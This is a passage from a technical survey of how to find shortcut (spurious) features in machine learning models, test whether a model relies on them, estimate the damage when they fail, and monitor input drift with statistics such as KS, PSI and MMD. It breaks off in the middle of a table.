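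BEE also cannot find a feature that is not named in its list of concepts, and a caption is unlikely to mention a slight blur or the noise pattern of a particular scanner. The filter can make mistakes too, because it relies on a language model to identify which concepts belong to the definition of a class. A related method, Lg, uses a language model to propose suspicious concepts from the captions and then measures how specific each one is to a class. Lg analyses the data and not the trained model, so it can flag correlations that the model never learned. On Waterbirds without counterexamples, penalising Lg's concepts gave a worst-group accuracy of 50.4%, between the results for random concepts and for BEE.

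Păduraru and colleagues argue that a single layer of weights can capture what a large network has learned, because spurious and core features tend to be linearly separable in the network's last layer. They add that a linear layer can isolate many meaningful features, and cite as evidence work with sparse autoencoders, which break an embedding down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

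### Finding shortcuts that have no name

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches the embedding space directly, so it doesn't need features to be described in words. It starts from cases that a model assigns to the same class, some correctly and some wrongly. If the model labels both a duck on a lake and a sparrow on a lake "waterbird", their embeddings may share a component that represents water.

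ShortcutProbe looks for a small set of directions that captures such components. If the columns of a matrix A are these directions and v is the embedding of a case, the shared component is the projection

s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv.

The algorithm chooses A so that the model's last layer, given only s, still predicts the class the cases share. Another term keeps s close to v, so that the component remains relevant to the case. The method then retrains the last layer to predict the right label from v while doing badly on s alone.

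The table compares worst-group accuracy after ordinary training and after ShortcutProbe.

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary training | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | 80.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | 45.6% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert | Findings in chest X-rays | 22.0% | 75.0% |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation between sentences | 67.0% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 58.5% | 79.9% |

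Better accuracy does not prove that the method found the shortcuts, because retraining still helped when Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones. A component shared by two classes is also not necessarily spurious, since a model may confuse wolves with huskies because they look alike. The method needs no group labels, but it does need informative mistakes. Using the training data instead of held-out data brought little improvement on Waterbirds because the model already classified most of the training images correctly.

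Waterbirds results are also hard to compare between papers. With ordinary training, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.3% in Zheng and colleagues' experiment but 57.3% in Kumar's. Kumar's corrected model was about as good as Zheng and colleagues' uncorrected one. The benefit of a method can be judged fairly only by comparing models within the same experiment.

### Removing parts of a single image

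*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding which parts of a single image a model used. The method is for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, or tokens (196 in the paper's experiments). It removes one patch at a time and records how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. It then divides the largest fall from removing a patch outside the object by the largest fall from removing one inside it.

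Suppose a model is 90% confident. Removing a patch with a watermark lowers its confidence to 50%, while removing the most important patch of the object lowers it to 70%. The ratio of the two drops is 0.40/0.20 = 2. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the object. A second version of the index compares the average influence of patches outside the object with that of patches inside it.

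Covering a patch of an image can mislead a model, because the model may react to the cover. When the researchers masked parts of images with a visible pattern, an older type of network mistook a panda for a soccer ball. Removing the patch avoids this common problem.

Kang and colleagues applied the method to 38,775 ImageNet photographs and three models with the same architecture but different training. They found several images in which a watermark had more influence than the object. For images that all three models classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 with ordinary supervised training and 0.35 with DINO, a method that first learns from unlabelled images. For images that at least one model got wrong, the averages were 0.94 and 0.83. The researchers conclude that mistakes are associated with greater reliance on the surroundings, but the second index supports this only for DINO,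 since it was slightly lower on the misclassified images for the other two models.

The method requires someone to mark where the object is, and a high ratio can result from poor marking. Among correctly classified images, the classes with the highest ratios included "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball". A space bar is part of a keyboard, so the rest of the keyboard counts as background, while a ping-pong ball may fill only one patch. Removing patches one at a time can also miss a shortcut that covers a large area. If water fills 100 patches, it is still visible in the other 99 after one is removed. Kang and colleagues have not tested the index against known spurious features, so it is better suited to choosing images for a person to inspect than to measuring how much a model relies on shortcuts.

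### Do explanations reveal a planted shortcut?

Explanation methods have the same purpose, and engineers have used them for longer. *Feature attribution* produces a heat map of the pixels that influenced a prediction. *Concept activation* measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user defines with examples. *Training-point ranking* lists the training cases that most influenced a prediction. Well-known demonstrations, such as a heat map showing that a model recognised wolves by the snow behind them, suggest that these methods could uncover shortcuts, but the researchers in such demonstrations usually know what they are looking for.

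Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with shortcuts they had planted. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added one of three artefacts (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. To check whether a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class with the artefact, they called the model spurious. If fewer than 10% switched for every artefact and class, they called it normal.

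They then measured how similar the heat maps were in different situations, using an index on which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table shows the results for hand X-rays with the hospital tag. An ideal heat map for a spurious model would mark only the tag.

| Heat maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
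|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heat maps marked the tag fairly well when the model relied on it, but they also marked it when the model did not. For dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the spurious model's (0.71). A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

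The comparison on untagged images represents the case of an engineer who does not know about the tag and inspects images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps would not alert this engineer. The guided backpropagation maps support this conclusion because they were much the same for both models. The other three methods gave considerably different maps for the two models, but an engineer usually has no normal model for comparison and would not know that a tag caused the difference.

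Concept activation produced fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. Training-point ranking placed training images with the artefact higher when the model was spurious. However, a user would have to choose a test image containing the artefact and recognise what the listed images had in common.

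Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. The median rating for a spurious model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible spurious signals, only those who used concept activation rejected it, with a median of 2.

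### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how these experiments measured similarity. They made heat maps of pure noise for two simple shapes, and the similarity index was still above 0.96 in every comparison. They therefore replaced the index with a task in which a classifier predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means the explanations contain no usable information.

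For each artefact, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple artificial images. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30. On images of three-dimensional shapes, the classifier scored between 0.99 and 1.00 with heat maps, between 0.68 and 0.87 with lists of influential training examples, and between 0.57 and 0.72 with concept-based explanations. With heat maps, it scored at least 0.98 even on images that did not contain the artefact and belonged to a class unrelated to it, although a person looking at these maps would see no sign of a problem.

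This shows that explanations contain much more information about shortcuts than people can extract from them. An operator cannot yet use this to find an unknown shortcut, because the classifier was trained on 70 models with the same artefact, and anyone who could supply those models would already know the artefact. The result on unrelated images also suggests that the classifier may have detected a general difference between the two sets of models without locating the shortcut.

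### The need for group labels

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters the heat maps that explain a model's decisions across a whole dataset. Each cluster should correspond to one way the model reaches its decisions. Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. The heat maps formed two clusters, one for zeros that the model recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. An analyst can inspect only a few maps from each cluster and give the whole cluster a group label.

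Many correction methods need group labels. Group DRO uses them to find the group with the highest loss, and Deep Feature Reweighting uses them to build a balanced sample on which to retrain the last layer. Delzer and Bender compared these two methods with three that use explanations, on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations. In most of their tests, only 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images belonged to the smallest group.

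The methods based on explanations generally did better, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It edits images until the model's prediction changes, has an expert or a second model check whether the true label has also changed, and retrains the model on the edited images whose true label has not. It requires this check but no group labels. The other methods needed group labels, which SpRAy did not reliably supply when the spurious feature was complex or the groups were very unequal in size. In the celebrity photographs, for example, gender shows in hairstyle, make-up, facial hair and face shape, so the heat maps do not form distinct clusters.

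Delzer and Bender also found that the shortage of counterexamples made choosing between models unreliable. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If one model's true accuracy on the group is 80% and another's is 60%, the worse model will score at least as well as the better one 54% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues chose their settings by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels. This works when the shortcut hurts one class more than another, but it can fail when the shortcut hurts all classes equally. In the two-feature example, the rule that follows S is right 95% of the time for both labels, so this criterion would strongly favor it over the rule that follows C. Collecting counterexamples by hand is therefore worthwhile once a search has suggested a feature. With 50 counterexamples instead of two, the measured accuracy of a model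 that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

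## Testing whether the model uses a feature and what its failure would cost

After a search suggests a feature, an analyst must test whether the model uses it. A correlation between the feature and the predictions does not show that it does. In the two-feature example, the predictions of a model that uses only S still agree with C in 77% of cases, because both features usually match the label. Flipping C while leaving S alone would never change a prediction, which shows that the model does not use C.

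Such a change is an *intervention*. It gives stronger evidence than a correlation because it separates the feature from everything that normally accompanies it. It is hard to change one feature of a real sentence, image or patient record while keeping the rest the same.

### Removing a cue from text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this test for text classifiers. Their main dataset was MultiNLI, in which each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small, older language models, in four steps:

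1. A large language model reads training examples without their labels, proposes cues and writes each one as an executable rule. One rule checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never" or "not".
2. Statistical tests select the rules that are associated with a label.
3. A screening test checks whether the classifier favours that label even when the cue contradicts the true label.
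4. A language model edits examples to remove the cue while preserving the label, and the researchers measure how the classifier's prediction changes.

The language model proposed 625 rules, and 172 remained after faulty and duplicate ones were removed. For each rule and label, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least as strong as the one observed if the two were unrelated. With three labels there are 516 tests, so up to 26 could pass at the 5% level by chance. To correct for this, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most 0.05·k/m, and keeps the first k. This aims to limit false discoveries to 5% of the associations kept. Each association also had to appear again in a separate 30% of the examples. Ravuru and Srivastava then selected the ten highest-scoring rules.

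The negation rule has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. It matches 31.6% of contradictions and about 14% of other pairs, so the odds of a match are 0.46 and 0.16. The paper's introduction gives 2.86 for the word "never" alone, but the detailed results show it is for the whole 21-word list.

The screening test uses examples with a misleading cue. For the negation rule, these are hypotheses that contain a negation but do not contradict the premise. All ten rules passed because both classifiers gave such examples the cue's usual label more often than they gave it to examples without the cue. This does not prove that the classifiers rely on the cues, because examples with a misleading cue may have something else in common.

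The edits provide the more direct evidence. One edit changed "no one knows this construction style" to "this construction style is unknown". The rule's code confirmed that the cue was gone, and a second language model, which was not given the original label, checked that the label still applied. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a cue as used if removing it lowered the predicted probability of its associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

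BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of them.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | Yes | No |
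| Opposite absolute terms, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | No | No |

RoBERTa did not respond clearly to three cues that BERT used, although both classifiers were tested on the same edited pairs. The odds ratio depends only on the data, so it cannot show whether a particular model relies on a cue. The cue with the highest odds ratio is weaker evidence for this. Ravuru and Srivastava report that neither classifier uses it, but removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by an average of 7.4 points. With only 27 pairs, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result is inconclusive.

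On two sets of film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 cues tested. These were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and removing them changed the predicted probability by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to recognise. However, an edit that preserves the sentiment has to express it in other words, so the classifier may well use "terrible" and respond just as strongly to its replacement.

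The researchers also used the rules to form groups for retraining, so they did not need human group labels. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs that share many words, but the first sentence entails the second in only half of them. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% with the best correction method, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, retraining BERT's last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups. The edits may have contributed little to this gain, since accuracy was 70.7% with all ten candidate rules and 71.8% with the nine that passed the strictest test, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

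### When an edit changes too much

A person checked 100 of the edits the language models had accepted and found that 94 preserved the label. But an edit that preserves the label can still change several things that affect the prediction. When an example contained more than one cue, UNMASK normally removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper bound on what each cue contributes. All ten CivilComments cues passed this test. Removing one cue at a time left the effect of interjections on BERT no longer clear.

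Language models also make changes that nobody requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score chatbot responses. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the initial vowel's effect on the score. The true effect should be close to zero.

One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that the opening vowel had lowered the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. The typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect between the two rewrites was zero. Across the dataset, comparing two rewrites gave estimates near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the error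 from using a single rewrite grew with the number of typos.

Rewriting twice works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effects simply add to the effect of the feature. UNMASK compares each edit with the original, so unwanted changes can still distort its results.

For image classifiers, the kind of edit that Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation makes can also show which features the model relies on. In an example from Delzer and Bender, the classifier is supposed to recognise smiles, so an edit that changes its decision should alter the mouth. If the edit instead makes a watermark more opaque and leaves the mouth unchanged, this suggests that the classifier is using a shortcut.

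### Correlated features in tables

Permutation importance, a common test of whether a model uses a feature, shuffles one column's values among all the cases and measures how much accuracy falls. Shuffling can create patients who could not exist, such as a small child with the height of an adult. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that the test is flawed because the model must extrapolate to such cases.

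Conditional permutation avoids most unrealistic combinations of feature values by shuffling values only among similar cases, such as children of the same age. In a simulation in *TRIP* (2025), ordinary permutation gave much higher scores to two correlated features than conditional permutation did. But *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that conditional permutation can err the other way, substantially underestimating the importance of highly correlated features.

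Suppose a hospital's records contain the same feature in two columns, S and D, which always agree, and the model uses only S. Shuffling S among all patients reduces accuracy from 95% to 50%, but shuffling it only among patients with the same value of D doesn't change accuracy. The first result is the correct estimate of the loss if a fault scrambles column S alone, and the second is the correct estimate if the hospital drops column S and retrains the model on D.

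The same choice arises with Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among its features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that an interventional version measures what happens when a feature is set to a given value, and a conditional version measures what happens when that value is observed. The two versions agree only if the features are independent. Researchers disagree about which to use in general, but an analyst estimating the effect of a particular failure should make the intervention resemble that failure. For example, if the same software fills columns S and D, the test should change both.

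### From reliance to expected damage

A model's reliance on a cue matters to an operator because of the errors it would cause if the cue failed. Let a be the model's accuracy when the cue and the label agree, b its accuracy when they conflict, and q the share of cases in which they agree. Then

accuracy(q) = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

If a = 0.98 and b = 0.40, accuracy is 95.1% at q = 0.95 and 69% at q = 0.50. Each fall of 10 percentage points in q lowers accuracy by 10·(a − b), or 5.8 points. An operator can use the formula to find when a shift becomes harmful, meaning it raises the model's risk by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. With a tolerance of 5 points, that happens when q falls from 0.95 to below about 0.86.

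The HANS results imply that ordinary BERT was right for about 99% of the pairs where word overlap agreed with the label and 5% of those where it conflicted. RoBERTa's figures were about 98% and 50%. With these values, the formula gives accuracies of 94.7% for BERT and 96.1% for RoBERTa at q = 0.95, so an ordinary test set would show little difference between the two models. At q = 0.50, as in HANS, the accuracies are 52.4% and 74.5%.

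The estimate of b is usually the least certain because conflicts are rare. A test set of 1,000 cases with q = 0.95 contains only 50 conflicts. If the model gets 20 of them right, the 95% interval for its accuracy at q = 0.50 runs from about 62% to 76%, even if a is known exactly.

The formula assumes that a and b stay fixed as q changes. They will change if the new conflicts are harder than the old ones, or if the mix of labels changes and the model is better at one label than another. Kumar's bird classifier had a different accuracy on each of the four combinations of bird and background. Estimating accuracy separately for each combination removes the dependence on the mix of labels, but it cannot correct for harder cases within a combination.

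The feature's own distribution may also stay the same when q falls. If the doctors in the earlier sepsis example switched to ordering blood tests on a fixed schedule, they might test as many patients as before, but an order would no longer indicate that a patient looked unwell. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns that monitoring only how often such an action occurs would miss the change in what the action predicts.

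Accuracy can understate the harm if people act on the model's probabilities. In the paper's example, a fixed model's Brier score (the mean squared error of its probabilities) is above 0.25 where the clinician's action is less reliable, which is worse than always predicting 50%. A model that gives 95% probability to whichever label S indicates also scores above 0.25 when q falls below 72.5%, although it is still right much more often than a coin toss.

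### Stress tests

The damage formula covers one cue at a time, but a new scanner may change many properties of an image together. To test image classifiers for such changes, engineers often alter brightness, contrast or sharpness. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compares these alterations with a generative model that redraws a patient's X-ray as if a different scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the anatomy.

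Researchers trained classifiers to detect pneumonia using images from one scanner, then tested them on redrawn images and on real images from another scanner. The changes in performance on the redrawn images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real changes, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional alteration. When the classifiers were moved to Philips scanners, the predicted change in average precision was off by an average of 0.017 for the redrawn images and at least 0.041 for the conventional alterations. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a classifier ranks pneumonia cases above others.

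The method did less well on mammograms, where the correlation was 0.69. It usually predicted the direction of the change correctly but underestimated its size, especially for one older scanner. Its average error there was 0.031, compared with 0.033 for a simple brightness correction. The method also needs images from the target scanner, but not disease labels, to train the generative model.

### The worst case in a stated set of shifts

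Instead of testing one shift, an analyst can define a set of plausible shifts and look for the most damaging one. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe each shift by a list of numbers δ and calculate

worst-case risk = max over δ in Δ of E_δ[ loss(f(X), Y) ],

where Δ is the set of shifts that the analyst considers plausible. For the damage formula, Δ is just a range of values for q. If q could fall as low as 0.70, the worst-case accuracy in the earlier example is 80.6%.

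The main example is a model that uses whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. Doctors order it for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. Adding the same number, between −2 and 2, to the log odds of an order in both groups can move the rate to anywhere from 5% to 73% for healthy patients and from 27% to 95% for sick ones. If the shifts are unlimited and can differ between the two groups, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which would break the model but is not a useful warning.

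The analyst can estimate the risk under each shift by giving more weight to existing cases that the shift would make more common. These estimates become unreliable when a few cases receive very large weights. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation. With a single δ, it is

risk(δ) ≈ risk(0) + g·δ + ½·h·δ²,

where g and h can be estimated from the original data. If δ raises the rate of testing, g is positive when the model does worse on tested patients than on otherwise similar untested ones.

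One test of the method used a classifier that predicted gender from artificial images of faces. The test allowed 31 possible changes in how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick occurred in different groups. The method found a shift that reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, a larger drop than any of 400 random shifts of the same size caused. Searching with the weighted estimates found a shift that reduced accuracy only to 88.9%. Allowing shifts four times as large produced an average drop of 23%, so a worst-case figure means little unless it is reported with the limit on shift size.

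*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) limits how far the whole distribution can move. An analyst might raise loan applicants' debt-to-income ratios within such a limit. This requires less knowledge of how the data arise, but Thams and colleagues argue that limits on distance can be overly pessimistic because they admit unrealistic shifts. With their own approach, a good worst-case result gives false confidence if the set of shifts considered omits the one that eventually happens.

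### Replaying changes from production

Stress tests can also copy changes that have already appeared in live data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies such changes to older data with known labels, so that a model can be tested before the new labels arrive. It distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that records it. If a music service's data show less listening, users may have lost interest, or the software may have failed to match users to their listening records and filled in zeros. Only the loss of interest makes users more likely to cancel.

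To simulate a software fault, the method damages the older data in the same way, for example by deleting ages at the rate they are now missing and filling the gaps as the live system does. To simulate a population change, it gives more weight to older cases that resemble current users, judging resemblance only by features that the faults have not affected. The model's accuracy on the altered and reweighted data is the estimate of its current accuracy. Repeating the calculation without one of the faults gives the expected gain from repairing it.

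Leest and colleagues added artificial faults to real datasets whose populations also differed. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

| Method | TableShift (12 datasets) | Music subscriptions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Reweight using all recorded features | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
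| Replay the fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Replay the population change only | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Replay both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Replaying both was usually best, but assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on loan defaults. Including the population change also improved estimates of the gain from repairs in every comparison. These experiments mostly assumed that engineers had identified every fault. With four faults at once, the estimates got worse as more faults went unidentified.

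Leest and colleagues also simulated 12 weeks of monitoring for the music service, with five added faults and labels that arrived after 37 days. In week 6, correcting a faulty payment category would have helped most, while restoring the many missing user profiles would have helped little. In week 9, the method correctly ranked fixing an error in currency units as the most valuable repair. Without the population change, it would have estimated that this repair made the model slightly worse.

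The replay missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall also occurred without the added faults, and the cancellation rate nearly doubled at the same time, but the cause of the fall is unknown. Reweighting assumes that users with the same values of the comparison features still behave as they did in the older data. If similar users suddenly become more likely to cancel, the replay cannot show the change until new labels arrive.

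## Detecting change in the inputs

An operator can replay a change in older data only after noticing it. Comparing recent inputs with older ones can reveal a change before anyone can measure the model's accuracy, because inputs arrive with every case while labels may take weeks.

Detecting a change in the inputs requires comparing a recent window, such as the past day's cases, with a reference sample, such as the data used to validate the model. A two-sample test calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if both samples came from the same distribution. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan et al., 2026) describes two kinds of reference. A moving reference, which contains the cases just before the window, helps to locate an abrupt change but can miss slow drift because each week resembles the one before. A fixed reference reveals slow drift as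 it accumulates, but it also picks up ordinary seasonal differences.

### One feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares the distribution of a numerical feature in the two samples. For every value z, the analyst finds the share of old cases and the share of new cases at or below z. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over z of | F_old(z) − F_new(z) |.

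Suppose 50% of the old patients are aged 60 or under, compared with 38% of the new ones, and the gap is smaller at every other age. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, is then 0.12. With 100 patients in each sample, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm only when D exceeds about 0.19. With 500 in each, the limit is 0.086, so the same gap would raise an alarm.

Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the feature's values into B bins and compares the share of old cases in each bin, p_i, with the share of new cases, q_i:

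PSI = Σ_i (p_i − q_i) · ln(p_i / q_i).

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives an invented example in which a language model sorts bank customers' messages into five categories. Balance inquiries rise from 25% to 40% of the messages, which adds 0.15 · ln(1.6) ≈ 0.07 to the PSI. The PSI across all five categories is 0.20.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual rule of thumb for the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book on credit scoring. Under this rule, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. These thresholds are the same for every sample size, although chance alone produces a much larger PSI in small samples.

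### The expected PSI when nothing has changed

Suppose both samples come from the same distribution, with a true share π_i in bin i. The observed shares p_i and q_i will both be close to π_i, so ln(p_i / q_i) is approximately (p_i − q_i)/π_i, and

PSI ≈ Σ_i (p_i − q_i)² / π_i.

With n old cases and m new ones, the average of (p_i − q_i)² is π_i(1 − π_i)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by π_i leaves (1 − π_i)(1/n + 1/m). The sum of (1 − π_i) over all the bins is B − 1, so

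expected PSI ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

The PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. With 10 bins, the 95th percentile is 16.9, so a test at the 5% level should raise an alarm when the PSI exceeds 16.9 · (1/n + 1/m). The table applies these formulas to a reference sample of 30,000.

| Cases in the new batch | Average PSI with no change | Threshold for 5% false alarms |
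|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

A fixed threshold of 0.25 is therefore too low for the smallest batch and far too high for the largest. In simulations with 10 equal bins and no change, Potgieter and colleagues found that the sample PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50 and 0.9% of samples of 100. When they introduced a shift with a true PSI of 0.1, the sample PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500.

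For the chi-square threshold, *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) recommends at least 400 cases in each sample and at least five expected cases in every bin. No bin can be empty, because the logarithm would be undefined. Analysts sometimes treat the reference shares as exact and use 1/m instead of (1/n + 1/m). Ba found that, with five categories and two samples of equal size, this mistake raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

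In very large samples, even a correct test will raise alarms for trivial differences. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose testing whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, such as 5 percentage points. The alarm then depends on the size of the change as well as the evidence for it, but someone still has to decide how large a change is worth investigating.

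### False alarms across many features

If a model has 100 features and each is tested daily at the 5% level, the tests will produce an average of five false alarms a day when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of a day without a false alarm is 0.6%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each of the 100 features at the 0.05% level keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%, or about 18 days a year. This makes each test less sensitive. With 500 cases in each sample, the KS statistic must exceed about 0.129, instead of 0.086, to raise an alarm. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is more likely to detect a change that affects several features at once. Neither correction accounts for repeating the tests every day. Daily monitoring requires tests that remain valid when the data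 are checked repeatedly.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms using Adult Income, a public dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 features. Each simulated day's batch was a random sample from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With a PSI threshold of 0.2, alarms occurred on all 30 days at a batch size of 50, and on an average of 29.0 days at 100, 12.2 at 150 and 1.6 at 200. There were none at batch sizes of 300 or more.

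The chi-square approximation explains the first of these results. With 10 bins and a batch of 50, each feature has about a 35% chance of exceeding 0.2, so at least one of 14 features would exceed it almost every day. With a batch of 100, however, the approximation predicts alarms on only about seven days if one feature is enough to raise an alarm. Bins containing very few people may account for some of the difference between the predicted and observed results. The experiment covers one dataset and five random seeds, so 200 is not a safe minimum for other data.

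Singh also credits the Bonferroni correction with substantially reducing false alarms, but the paper's table gives identical results with and without it at every batch size. The KS test raised alarms on at most 0.4 of 30 days on average, whereas 14 independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one on about half the days. It is unclear how the experiment combined the features into a daily alarm, so its comparison of detectors is less informative than its results for PSI.

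### Changes in how features combine

Testing each feature separately can miss a change completely, however many cases are tested. In the two-feature example, C matches the label 80% of the time and S matches it 95% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.80 · 0.95 + 0.20 · 0.05 = 77% of cases. If S becomes uninformative, the two features agree only 50% of the time. But each feature is still +1 in half the cases and −1 in half, so neither feature's own distribution has changed.

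| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| C = +1, S = +1 | 38.5% | 25% |
| C = −1, S = −1 | 38.5% | 25% |
| C = +1, S = −1 | 11.5% | 25% |
| C = −1, S = +1 | 11.5% | 25% |

The true PSI is zero for each feature separately but 0.33 for the four combinations. With 100 old and 100 new cases, the fall in the agreement rate is about four standard errors. Checking every pair is less practical in a model with many features, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs. It would also miss changes that appear only in combinations of three or more features.

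*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a kernel k(x, x′), which measures the similarity of two cases, usually giving 1 for identical cases and values closer to 0 for more distant ones. Then

MMD² = average k between old cases + average k between new cases − 2 · average k between old and new cases.

If the distributions are the same, old cases are as similar to new ones as they are to each other, and MMD² is zero apart from sampling error. Suppose the kernel gives 0.37 when two cases differ in one of the two features and 0.14 when they differ in both. After S fails, MMD² is 0.497 + 0.468 − 2 · 0.468 = 0.029. To judge whether chance could produce such a value, the analyst repeatedly pools the old and new cases, splits them at random and recalculates MMD².

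Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If the samples are equal in size and nothing has changed, its expected accuracy is 50%. In the example, the best rule is to answer "old" when C and S agree and "new" when they disagree, which is right 63.5% of the time. The classifier must be able to learn this interaction, because a linear one that only adds the effects of C and S would do no better than chance.

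In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on two collections of small images. They simulated changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing images from one class, then measured how often each method detected a change.

| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
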